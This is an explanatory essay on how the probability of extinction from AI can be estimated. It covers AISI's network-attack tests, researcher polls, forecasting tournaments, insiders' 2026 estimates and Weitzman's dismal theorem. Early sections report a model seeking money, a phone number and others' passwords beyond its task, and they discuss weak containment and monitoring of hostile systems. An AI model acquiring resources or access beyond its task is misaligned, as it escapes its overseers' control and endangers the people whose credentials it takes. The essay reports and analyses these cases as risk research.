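The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real company might also have noticed an intruder within 15 hours. Still, the models found routes the designers had not built in, for less than many consultants charge for an hour. This is evidence against the idea that people could easily contain a hostile system on an ordinary corporate network. The test did not show whether a system would be hostile, because AISI had told the models to attack.

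AI agents' improving hacking skills would matter less if people could reliably see what the agents were doing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026), written for AISI, reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than the institute had expected.

The risk of misuse depends on what a person and a model can do together. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. But an attempt at misuse doesn't show that the model made the person more dangerous. Researchers need a comparison group to find that out.

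*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from the AI models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is better evidence than a written exam, because a model can answer questions about laboratory work perfectly and still be little use to someone who has never done any. The result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that there can be a large gap between a model's knowledge and what people achieve with it.

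The result doesn't rule out a moderate effect. Suppose the trial had two equal groups and half of the unaided people succeeded at some task. The aided group's success rate would have had to be about 16 percentage points higher for the difference to be statistically significant. The participants were also novices, and a model that can't turn a beginner into a competent biologist might still help someone with training.

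Most importantly, the models tested are out of date. In eight months, models in AISI's network tests went from succeeding in three of ten attempts on an easy target to succeeding in every attempt on a hard one, and more than a year has passed since mid-2025. Laboratory skill may improve more slowly than hacking, because a model can't do the physical work itself. Only a new trial with current models could show how much has changed.

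### Why both sides can claim the record

A sceptic can point out that all of Anthropic's incidents required a misconfigured test, a model without its safeguards and an instruction to hack. The models stuck to their exercises, and the damage was small. The remedies were ordinary engineering. AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of its work within two months, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour.

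Those who fear existential risk from AI see the same events as what they had predicted. While pursuing a narrow task, Mythos 5 looked for money, a phone number and other people's passwords, which is broadly consistent with instrumental convergence. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the models can do.

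Like the warnings from company executives, the incidents should change a person's estimate of the risk only if they were more likely under one view than the other. If they were twice as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one, someone who started at 5% should move to about 9.5%. Both sides expected badly designed tests to produce some bad behaviour, so the incidents alone don't justify a large change. They give more reason to doubt present safeguards, but very little evidence that any model seeks power for purposes beyond its task.

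Estimates of the probability of catastrophe should rise if models in everyday use acquired money or access they did not need for their tasks, kept going after a clear order to stop, or hid one another's misconduct. They should also rise if such behaviour became more common as models grew more capable, despite efforts to train it away.

The estimated risk should fall if outside investigators examined random samples of real use at several companies and found that serious misbehaviour was becoming rarer in more capable models. The investigators would need to show that they could catch misbehaviour planted to test them, because otherwise finding none would mean little. They would also need very large samples. If they found no serious incidents in a million tasks, the true rate could still be as high as three in a million, or 3,000 incidents in every billion tasks.

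## Whether anyone can put a probability on extinction from AI

If two people put the risk at 5% and 0.1%, and both double their estimates after reading about the same hacking incidents, their estimates will still differ by a factor of fifty. The starting estimate therefore matters more than the incidents. Carlsmith calculated his by multiplying the probabilities of his premises, but most figures in public debate come from polls of AI researchers, forecasting contests and people who work at AI companies.

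### Polls of AI researchers

In October 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and reported them in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Nearly everyone got one of three questions, at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The paper's 2024 preprint gives these results:

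| Stated cause | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| People's inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. None of these figures is an estimate of p, since all three questions also cover outcomes that people survive.

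The first two rows are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all of the ways combined. Yet people who were asked the narrower question gave higher answers, and a gap that large between the means would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The narrower question probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine. The respondents were also inconsistent about dates. They gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but didn't give them the same chance of being able to do every job until 2116.

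The median probability for extremely bad outcomes has also been oddly steady, at 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Between the last two, the expected date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. These results are compatible because the question about bad outcomes had no deadline, but having less time to prepare ought to make some difference to the risk. For many respondents, 5% may just mean "unlikely, but not negligible".

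Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and critics suspect that those who were worried were more likely to respond. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. People who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. That result is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it means that many of the answers came from people who had barely considered the question. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, likewise found that many AI experts know little about the main ideas in AI safety. The poll does refute the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried, which is one of the uses AI Impacts suggests for it.

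AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey of AI researchers, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is an opinion about policy, and a researcher could hold it whether they put the probability of extinction at 1% or at 50%.

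### Forecasters who compete for accuracy

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran a tournament on existential risks from June to October 2022. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it brought together specialists in the various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. The 169 participants worked in teams and competed for money. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that combining the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction would lead the two groups to converge on good estimates, but they did not.

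The median superforecaster put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, the median AI expert at 3%, and the median specialist in existential risk more broadly at 4.75%. The AI experts disagreed widely, with a quarter of them at 0.25% or below and another quarter at 12% or above. Few participants changed their minds during four months of argument, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others.

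*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the institute's next debate, among a smaller group of 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The participants estimated the chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 32% among the worried participants and 1% among the sceptics. Much of the disagreement came from general views of how the world works, which arguments about AI don't easily change.

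Superforecasters have the better record, but they earned it mostly on politics and world events, and their record on AI is worse. They gave a 2.3% chance to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and one did so in July 2025 (Longterm Wiki, *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*). Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

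These errors weaken a low estimate of p if it assumes slow AI progress, but not if it assumes people will keep control of very capable systems. Nobody has yet had the chance to test the second assumption.

Superforecasters' predictions of AI capability no longer lag behind the experts'. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters expected that by 2028 AI would complete software tasks that take people eight hours four times out of five, while experts expected this by 2030. Both groups were still too cautious about the near future. In April and May, they predicted that the longest tasks AI could complete at that success rate would rise from an hour and a half to about three and a half hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a measurement of just over three hours.

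The latest risk estimates are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers May and June. Its expert panel estimated the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity died within five years:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
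| Rapid: matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts' median forecast, without assuming either scenario, was 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Most such catastrophes would leave survivors, so p should be lower. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a similar catastrophe about a 2.1% chance by 2100, more than five times their figure for extinction.

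Some panellists doubted that deaths would reach a tenth of humanity because they expected earlier disasters to make governments act. An estimate that is low for this reason depends on governments taking precautions, so using it to argue against them would be circular.

### What insiders said in September 2026

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He gave no probability, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, soon replied with a personal estimate of more than 10% within the next decade. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes his reply, which says "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10%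 Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he also described the risk from current models as low.

Other researchers joined in. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure that The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collects estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. In November the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris posted another, which Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes. They were not all estimating the same thing:

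| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | none in the post |
| Nanda | at least 10% | extinction | not reported | not reported |
| Irving | about 50% | extinction | none given | not reported |
| Williams | 70% | extinction | three years | no regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Shlegeris | maybe 20% | death, enslavement, or disruption from events such as war or the release of bioweapons | one year | none in the post |

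Shlegeris's figure in the second column is twice Hubinger's, but these figures don't show whether he is twice as worried about extinction. Even specialists mix up outcomes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei put the probability of a catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" at between 10% and 25%. The Forecasting Research Institute credits him with a 25% estimate for human extinction. These may be separate remarks, but a catastrophe on that scale need not kill everyone.

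The posts had far more effect than the polls. Smith recounts that within a week, Barack Obama was urging Democrats to focus on AI risk and Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to ban superintelligence. Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, and Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis quickly agreed. Donald Trump resisted. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026), security experts told Scientific American that the incidents already on record warranted tighter oversight, not panic.

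Smith was puzzled by the reaction, because other researchers had resigned with similar warnings since 2023 and the poll results were public. Insiders see models that outsiders can't, so their alarm could reflect something new. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. But Hubinger's stated reason is the lack of a plan for superintelligence, which outsiders can judge for themselves.

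### How the question changes the answer

People who choose to work on AI safety usually thought the danger was serious before they started, so their high estimates partly reflect who takes such jobs. An event's audience can show the same effect. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people attending an event about AI risk at Harvard answered a question adapted from Grace and colleagues' survey of researchers. Before the event began, the attendees' median estimate was about 50%, compared with the researchers' 5%. The wording differed slightly and the surveys were more than two years apart, but much of the gap probably reflects who decided to attend.

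Wording can matter far more than that. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a 2023 survey by the institute about human extinction by 2100 from any cause. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, gave 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. AI Impacts points out that this result is unusually extreme and that the smaller answers aren't necessarily more accurate. Both versions influence the answers, because people tend to choose whole numbers when asked for percentages and tiny probabilities after seeing examples like lightning.

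A person who thinks the chance is one in a million can't easily say so in whole numbers from 0 to 100. AI Impacts replies that such a person would write 0 or 1, not 5, so rounding could hardly explain a median of 5%. That is right, but the scale still leaves very low probabilities almost unmeasured. Someone who answers 1% might believe the chance is 1% or 0.001%, and the second would justify only a thousandth as much spending.

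### The argument for ignoring the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that governments should not rely on any of these estimates. They think a forecaster can convince a sceptic only by pointing to similar past events, a tested theory or a record of accurate forecasts, and that none of these is available for extinction from AI.

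Extinction from AI has no good reference class, which is the statistical term for a group of similar cases from which to estimate a probability. An insurer, for example, can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but they can't tell from these whether developers can build superintelligence or keep control of it. Scientists can estimate the risk of human extinction from an asteroid without a past example, because they have seen thousands of small impacts, can work out from them how rare large ones are, and can use physics to estimate how large a fatal one would be. Nobody has a comparable theory of technology and politics from which to estimate the risk from AI.

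They argue that a good track record doesn't help either, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes overestimating rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts, except never below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, showing reliably that the first is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts, even under the more sensitive of two standard scoring rules.

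This part of the argument is overstated. The number of questions needed is so large because luck in which questions each forecaster gets matters much more than the small difference in their skill. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough under the same rule. Researchers could then identify someone who habitually overestimates the probability of rare events. But a thousand questions about coups, epidemics and bankruptcies wouldn't show that a forecaster understood superintelligence, so the lack of a reference class remains a serious problem.

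Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using such forecasts to restrict what people may do, when nobody can justify the numbers to the people who lose by the restrictions. They don't object to the forecasts as research. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and journalist Harford (2026) was similarly scathing about Hubinger's post, and asked why people who find the subject too complicated don't "just make up a number".

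### What refusing to give a number implies

AI Impacts answers that policy always rests on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone states them. Suppose a government rejects a measure that would cost each citizen $1,000 and eliminate the risk of extinction. At a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, rejecting it makes sense on cost grounds only if the probability of extinction is below 1 in 10,000. The government may instead be rejecting the measure because it doubts the measure would work, but that is also a judgement about probability.

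Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development. That rules out any restriction that is worth having only if the risk is large, so in practice they treat the risk as small. They also say that such restrictions would probably increase existential risk. A commenter on their essay asked how they could know that if forecasts are so unreliable. Their best defence is that anyone who wants to limit other people's freedom should carry the burden of proof. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't help estimate the probability of extinction, and it applies much less to funding safety research than to banning AI models.

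Even poor estimates can also rule out extreme views. Field cites Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who considers it effectively zero. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the tournament's AI experts were right, at 3%, can't consistently put p below 0.3%. Someone who gives the superforecasters' 0.38% the same one-in-ten chance can't put p above about 90%. The method works only if the experts deserve that much weight. Narayanan and Kapoor note that nobody would take them seriously if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. AI experts differ from people who predict aliens in the quality of their reasons, so polls and tournaments can't replace the arguments about training, power and control.

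### A range, and what would narrow it

The evidence supports a range for p by 2100 of roughly 0.4% to 10%. The low end is the superforecasters' median from 2022. The high end is near both the lower of the insiders' figures and the expert panel's estimate for a catastrophe under rapid progress. The updated text of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a March 2026 forecast from the prediction site Metaculus of about 3% for extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100. The true figure could lie outside the range, because all these people could share the same mistake. Nobody knows enough to justify picking a single value from the middle.

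Learning how fast AI progresses would narrow the uncertainty about this risk soonest. By the panel's figures, an expert who now puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 2% should raise it to about 5% if AI matches the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030, and lower it to about 1% if AI is still only an assistant by then.

Forecasters could also settle many smaller questions within a few years. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores one set of predictions about AI capabilities. The institute's panel has also made predictions about harm, including a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. But sceptics expect accidents too, so such an event would do little to show who is right about extinction.

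The most useful questions are those on which worried and sceptical forecasters disagree. Suppose the worried group gives a 40% chance that within two years some AI system in ordinary use will resist a clear order to stop and then keep control of its computers for a week, while the sceptics give it 5%. The odds that the worried group is right would rise eightfold if this happened and fall by more than a third if it didn't. One such question could mislead, but either side would find it hard to explain away the results of a dozen on different subjects.

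AI systems may make forecasts of rare events much easier to test. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute has started publishing their estimates of catastrophic risk. Researchers could give one system thousands of questions about rare events, worded in several ways, and see whether it overestimates the probabilities or changes its answers with the wording. Alexander says that nobody yet knows how well the systems' forecasting skill carries over to unusual questions, including conditional ones about what would happen if some other event occurred. How much a particular precaution would reduce the probability of extinction is a conditional question of this kind.

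## Weitzman's argument from climate change

Climate economists faced unmeasurable probabilities of disaster before AI forecasters did. Many left the most extreme warming out of their calculations because they could not say how likely it was. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that this uncertainty was a reason for more concern. If two dangers are otherwise alike, he argued, a risk-averse society should worry more about the one whose probability is harder to estimate. His argument used ordinary expected utility theory, with no special rule about caution.

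### The climate estimates

Weitzman began with 22 studies of how far the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, cited all of them in 2007. Giving the studies equal weight, he estimated a 5% chance of more than 7°C of warming and roughly a 1% chance of more than 10°C.

He thought these figures left something out, because warming could release greenhouse gases from thawing permafrost and cause further warming. A standard formula for such feedback is

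warming = 1.2°C / (1 − g)

Here g measures how strongly warming causes further warming. Warming of 7°C corresponds to a g of about 0.83. One study suggested that the missing gases would add 0.067 to g, which would raise 7°C to 11.5°C and 10°C to 22.6°C. As g approaches 1, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero, so a small error in g produces a very large error in temperature.

In 2009, Weitzman rounded the results to a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C about two centuries ahead, if governments cut emissions only gradually. He called these estimates "wildly uncertain" and said they were not based on hard science. His argument requires only that the chance of extreme warming is not negligible and that nobody can measure it well.

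Such temperatures have not occurred for hundreds of millions of years. In 2011 Weitzman cited research finding that, with 11°C to 12°C of warming, the places where more than half of people live today would get hot enough at least once a year to kill people after about six hours of exposure.

The usual economic models nevertheless implied that extreme warming would do only modest economic harm. One well-known formula puts the damage from 10°C of warming at 19% of world output. If the economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year for two centuries, that damage would leave people about 44 times as rich as now instead of 55 times, which is equivalent to growth of 1.9% a year. The formula's designer had intended it only for small temperature changes, and Weitzman did not believe its result for large ones, so he built a model in which losses could be far greater.

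### How an unknown scale produces a fat tail

The model has two dates, the present and about two centuries later. Consumption today is set to 1, and C is future consumption after subtracting all damage from climate change. Weitzman works with Y, the natural logarithm of C. Y is 0 if future consumption equals today's, 0.69 if it is twice as high, −0.69 if it is half as high, and −4.6 if it is 1% of today's level.

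Y depends on chance:

Y = μ + s × Z

μ (mu) is the average outcome, Z is a random shock of ordinary size, and s is the scale that turns the shock into a small or large change in people's lives. Climate sensitivity plays roughly this role in the real problem. Weitzman assumes that people know μ but have to estimate s.

People have two sources of knowledge about the scale s. One is n past observations, which Weitzman suggests thinking of as the findings of n scientific or economic studies. The other is what they believed before seeing any data. Weitzman represents this prior belief by a curve proportional to s^(−k), so doubling s divides its prior density by 2^k. A high k means that people already had strong grounds for thinking large scales unlikely. He chose this form because beliefs about s should not depend on the units used to measure it, and only a power of s meets that condition.

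Not knowing the scale of the shocks makes extreme outcomes more likely. Suppose the shocks follow a normal curve whose standard deviation, s, is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The chance of a shock more than 9 units below the average is essentially zero if s is 1 and 0.135% if s is 3, so overall it is about 0.07%. Under a single normal curve with the same average and variance, the chance would be about 0.003%. Uncertainty about s therefore makes such an outcome about 24 times as likely.

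In Weitzman's model s can take any positive value. Averaging the normal curves over all of them, weighted by how well each fits the data and the prior, gives a Student-t distribution:

f(y) ∝ [1 + (y − μ)² / (n × v)]^(−(n+k)/2)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and v is the variance of the observations. With plenty of data, this curve looks almost exactly like a normal curve near the centre. Far from the centre, it falls only as a power of the distance, with exponent n + k. More evidence or a stronger prior makes the tail fall more steeply, but no finite amount of either makes it fall exponentially, as a thin tail does.

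The same thing happens with other kinds of shock, even if Z has a fixed worst value. Anyone who knew s could then rule out losses beyond a certain size, but people who don't know s can't, because it might be larger than they think.

### The price that becomes infinite

Weitzman then asks how much consumption people today would give up for one extra unit guaranteed in the future, however badly things have gone by then. With relative risk aversion η, the unit's value to someone who consumes C is C^(−η), or exp(−ηY). At η = 2, the unit is worth 10,000 times as much if consumption has fallen to 1% of its current level.

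The price today is the average of this value over all possible futures:

price of a sure future unit = E[β × exp(−ηY)]

E stands for that average, and β (beta) is the discount factor, the weight people give to future utility compared with present utility.

If people knew s and the shocks were normal, the price would be β × exp(−ημ + ½η²s²). Take η = 2, β = 1 and μ = 4, so people expect to become about 55 times as rich. The price is 0.0025 units if s is 1, one unit if s is 2, and about 22,000 units if s is 3. Discounting future utility by 1% a year for two centuries divides the price by only about seven and a half. Economists had argued bitterly about that discount rate, and Weitzman concluded that their dispute might matter less than the uncertainty about s.

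When people don't know s, the price is infinite. The expectation sums the probability density times the value of the extra unit over every possible outcome. The table shows both quantities at progressively worse outcomes in the bad tail, for η = 2 and n + k = 20, with the curve centred at zero. The last three columns compare each row with the first row.

| Y | Consumption compared with today | Density | Value of the extra unit | Density × value |
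|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1/148 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −10 | 1/22,000 | 9.5 × 10^−7 | 22,000 | 0.02 |
| −20 | 1/485 million | 9.1 × 10^−13 | 1.1 × 10^13 | 10 |
| −40 | 1/(2.4 × 10^17) | 8.7 × 10^−19 | 2.5 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^12 |

Each doubling of the distance from the centre divides the density by 2^20, or about a million, and squares the value of the extra unit. At first the density falls faster than the value rises, and their product drops to 0.02. Once the value is large enough, squaring it more than offsets the fall in density, and the product keeps growing. A larger n + k only delays this turning point. With a normal curve of known scale, the density would fall faster than the value rises, and the sum would stay finite.

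The probability of a disaster falls as a power of its size, while the harm to welfare, measured by the value to people of an extra unit of consumption, grows exponentially. Weitzman credits John Geweke with first noticing, in 2001, that expected utility can break down in this way.

### A floor under consumption

The lower rows of the table describe impossible lives. Someone who now consumes 50,000 dollars' worth of goods a year would have about two dollars' worth in the second row and a hundredth of a cent's worth in the third. People would have died long before, and death is not an infinite loss by the measures economists use. Weitzman therefore sets a minimum level of consumption, D, below which people die. He gives death a utility of zero and changes the utility function to

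U(C) = [C^(1−η) − D^(1−η)] / (1 − η)

for any C of at least D.

To choose D, he uses the value of a statistical life, written as a multiple λ (lambda) of a person's consumption. For someone who consumes 1 unit, the utility lost by dying is U(1). Extra consumption makes up for a tiny risk of death only if U(1) equals λ times the utility of one more unit, and at C = 1 that utility is exactly 1. Setting U(1) = λ and solving for D gives

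D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η−1))

The formula for D works for every λ only if η is above 1, which Weitzman assumes. At η = 2, it reduces to D = 1/(1 + λ). He puts the value of a statistical life at very roughly 100 times a person's yearly consumption, so λ is roughly 100 and D is about 1% of today's consumption.

But the model is about the end of civilisation, or of life on Earth as we know it, and Weitzman thinks the λ for that must be much higher. At λ = 1,000 the floor drops to 0.1%. He has no way to measure this λ and admits that using it at all is artificial. He defends it only as better than the alternatives.

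The floor makes the price finite, because an extra unit can never be worth more than it is at D. At η = 2 and β = 1, that maximum is (1 + λ)², which is about 10,000 when λ is 100 and about a million when λ is 1,000.

Weitzman can now state the dismal theorem. For any given n and k,

E[β × exp(−ηY), with consumption never below D] → ∞ as λ → ∞

For any prior of the kind Weitzman describes, and any amount of evidence, the price of a sure future unit of consumption grows without limit as λ rises. The theorem holds for any utility function whose relative risk aversion stays above some positive number however poor people become.

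The result depends on the order in which n and λ grow. If λ is fixed, enough evidence will bring the price close to its true value, because the data will show that consumption near the floor is too unlikely to matter. If the evidence is fixed, a large enough λ will outweigh it. In practice, an analyst has limited evidence and only a vague idea of λ, and so can't tell which effect dominates.

### Why a finite answer is still a problem

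Many critics thought the infinite result showed that the model was wrong, because it implied that people should give up everything to prevent a disaster. Weitzman agreed that the infinity shouldn't be taken literally, and in 2011 called it a "side show".

An economist can easily avoid the infinite result by limiting how bad the worst outcome is, cutting off the distribution at some point, or starting with a prior in which the probability of large values of s falls faster than any negative power of s. Each of these gives a finite answer, but its size depends on the limit, cut-off or prior chosen. Economists can't tell from the evidence which choice is right, because the evidence comes from ordinary outcomes and the choice concerns extreme ones.

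This difficulty doesn't arise when the tail is thin and its scale is known. With a normal curve, η = 2 and s = 1, ignoring outcomes more than six units below the average changes the price by only about 0.003%. Two economists who cut off the curve at different points would still agree about what to do, whereas with a fat tail they might reach opposite conclusions from the same studies.

The theorem also concerns the tail of log consumption, which differs from the tail of temperature. In the standard damage formula, consumption falls only in proportion to 1/T² when the warming T is very large. Each doubling of warming cuts consumption to about a quarter, so even a fat-tailed temperature distribution may do limited harm to welfare. Weitzman preferred a formula in which consumption falls in proportion to exp(−γT²), where γ (gamma) is a small constant. The two formulas can give almost the same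 losses below 5°C, where there is some evidence, but they diverge at higher temperatures. He could not prove that his formula was better at those temperatures, but he pointed out that nobody could disprove it.

Economists often run a climate model many times with randomly chosen inputs and average the results, which can hide the risk of rare disasters. If a disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in each run, 1,000 runs have about a 90% chance of missing it entirely. The average will then look precise but leave out what may be the largest part of the expected loss. Weitzman wanted economists to run far more of the worst scenarios, including those that destroy 99% of consumption or more, and then weight them by their small probabilities.

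### What a society would pay

A society can't give up more than it has, so the amount it would pay for safety is finite even if the price of one sure unit is infinite. Its willingness to pay is the largest share of consumption, w, that it would give up to remove the risk entirely. Weitzman reports one example, and his utility function gives a simple formula for w.

At η = 2 the function becomes U(C) = (1 + λ) − 1/C. Today's consumption of 1 has a utility of λ, and death has a utility of 0. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe. A society that does nothing has an expected utility of (1 − p)λ. One that pays w and removes the risk is certain to survive with consumption of 1 − w. The most it would pay is the w that makes the two equally good:

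(1 + λ) − 1/(1 − w) = (1 − p)λ

Rearranging gives 1/(1 − w) = 1 + pλ, and therefore

w = pλ / (1 + pλ)

Weitzman takes λ = 1,000 and a 0.5% probability of a catastrophe that ends life. Then pλ is 5, and w is 5/6, or 83% of consumption. The next table gives w for other values.

| Probability of catastrophe | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
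| 0.5% | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 5% | 83% | 98% | 99.8% |

The answer depends only on the product pλ, so a tenfold error in λ changes it as much as a tenfold error in the probability. For a risk of 0.1%, the three values of λ give answers from 9% to 91%. Weitzman thought λ could be estimated to within a factor of about ten at best, so the formula realistically leaves a range about this wide.

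If λ counts years of consumption, as the figure of 100 does, then the 83% for w is a share of a single year's consumption, which the society pays once to remove one risk. The example ignores discounting. It also assumes that the payment removes the whole danger, so 83% is a ceiling rather than a recommended budget.

A simpler method is to multiply p by λ, as agencies do when they value small risks. In Weitzman's example, this gives five years' consumption, which no society could pay out of one year's. The two methods agree when pλ is small but diverge when it is large, because each further sacrifice makes the society poorer and its remaining consumption more valuable.

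Weitzman used the simpler method in 2011. He took a 1 in 20 chance of at least 10°C of warming, assumed this would amount to the death of humanity, and valued a statistical life at about 200 years' income. The result was ten years' income per person, whereas the formula gives 91% of one year's consumption for the same inputs. He said his calculation had "many serious flaws" and offered it mainly to show how hard it is to set an upper limit on what people should be willing to pay.

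### A precautionary principle with a test

Weitzman describes the dismal theorem as a "generalized precautionary principle". Where losses could be practically unlimited, people can never learn enough about the worst outcomes from experience alone to make λ irrelevant. He expects economists who leave the tail out of their calculations to explain why it doesn't matter. This is a weaker requirement than the strong precautionary principle, since an economist could meet it and still recommend going ahead.

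Almost any activity could conceivably lead to ruin, and Weitzman recognises that taking the theorem too literally might freeze all progress. He therefore wants people to judge case by case how far their knowledge limits the tail. Sometimes they know that the total damage is limited because only a small part of society's wealth is at stake, as when a bridge collapses. Where the damage could be worldwide, the judgement depends on k + n, the strength of prior knowledge plus the amount of relevant observation. When k + n is high, the tail is thin enough for ordinary methods to work unless λ is extremely large.

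Weitzman thought other dangers besides climate change might qualify, and he listed biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, strangelets, pandemics, "runaway computer systems" and nuclear proliferation. (Strangelets are a hypothetical form of matter that might convert the whole planet into more of itself.) He compared only two of these with climate change in any detail.

The first was engineered crops, whose genes people fear might escape and wreck natural ecosystems. Weitzman replies that mutations have been arising in nature for millions of years, and only the fittest have survived. A plant altered to suit farmers is unlikely to do better in the wild than plants that evolved there. Breeders can also add genes that stop a crop from reproducing. All this is prior knowledge, so k is high. His argument is persuasive for food crops, but it barely applies to an organism designed to spread and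 kill.

For asteroids, n is high. Astronomers know a good deal about their orbits and how often large ones have hit the Earth, so they can estimate the danger with some confidence. Weitzman considers an impact of a size that occurs once in a hundred million years, which has a probability of about two in a million over two centuries. He says the 1% chance he assigns to a climate cataclysm is roughly 10,000 times greater, though by these figures it is about 5,000 times greater.

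There are few observations relevant to current climate change because, as far as anyone knows, nothing has ever added so much greenhouse gas to the atmosphere so quickly. There is also no well-established principle that puts a comfortable limit on the result. Weitzman therefore ranked climate change well above the other two, though he admitted that ranking it above the whole list might be "little more than raw intuition".

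Wagner and Weitzman (2015) returned to the comparison in *How does climate stack up against other worst case scenarios*, now using 6°C as the threshold for catastrophe and putting the chance of exceeding it at about 10%. They argued that governments were doing far less about climate change than they needed to, whereas testing technology to deflect asteroids would take only 2 to 3 billion dollars and ten years of research. They also argued from precedent, since about three million years ago the air held as much carbon dioxide as it does today and the sea was up to 20 metres higher.

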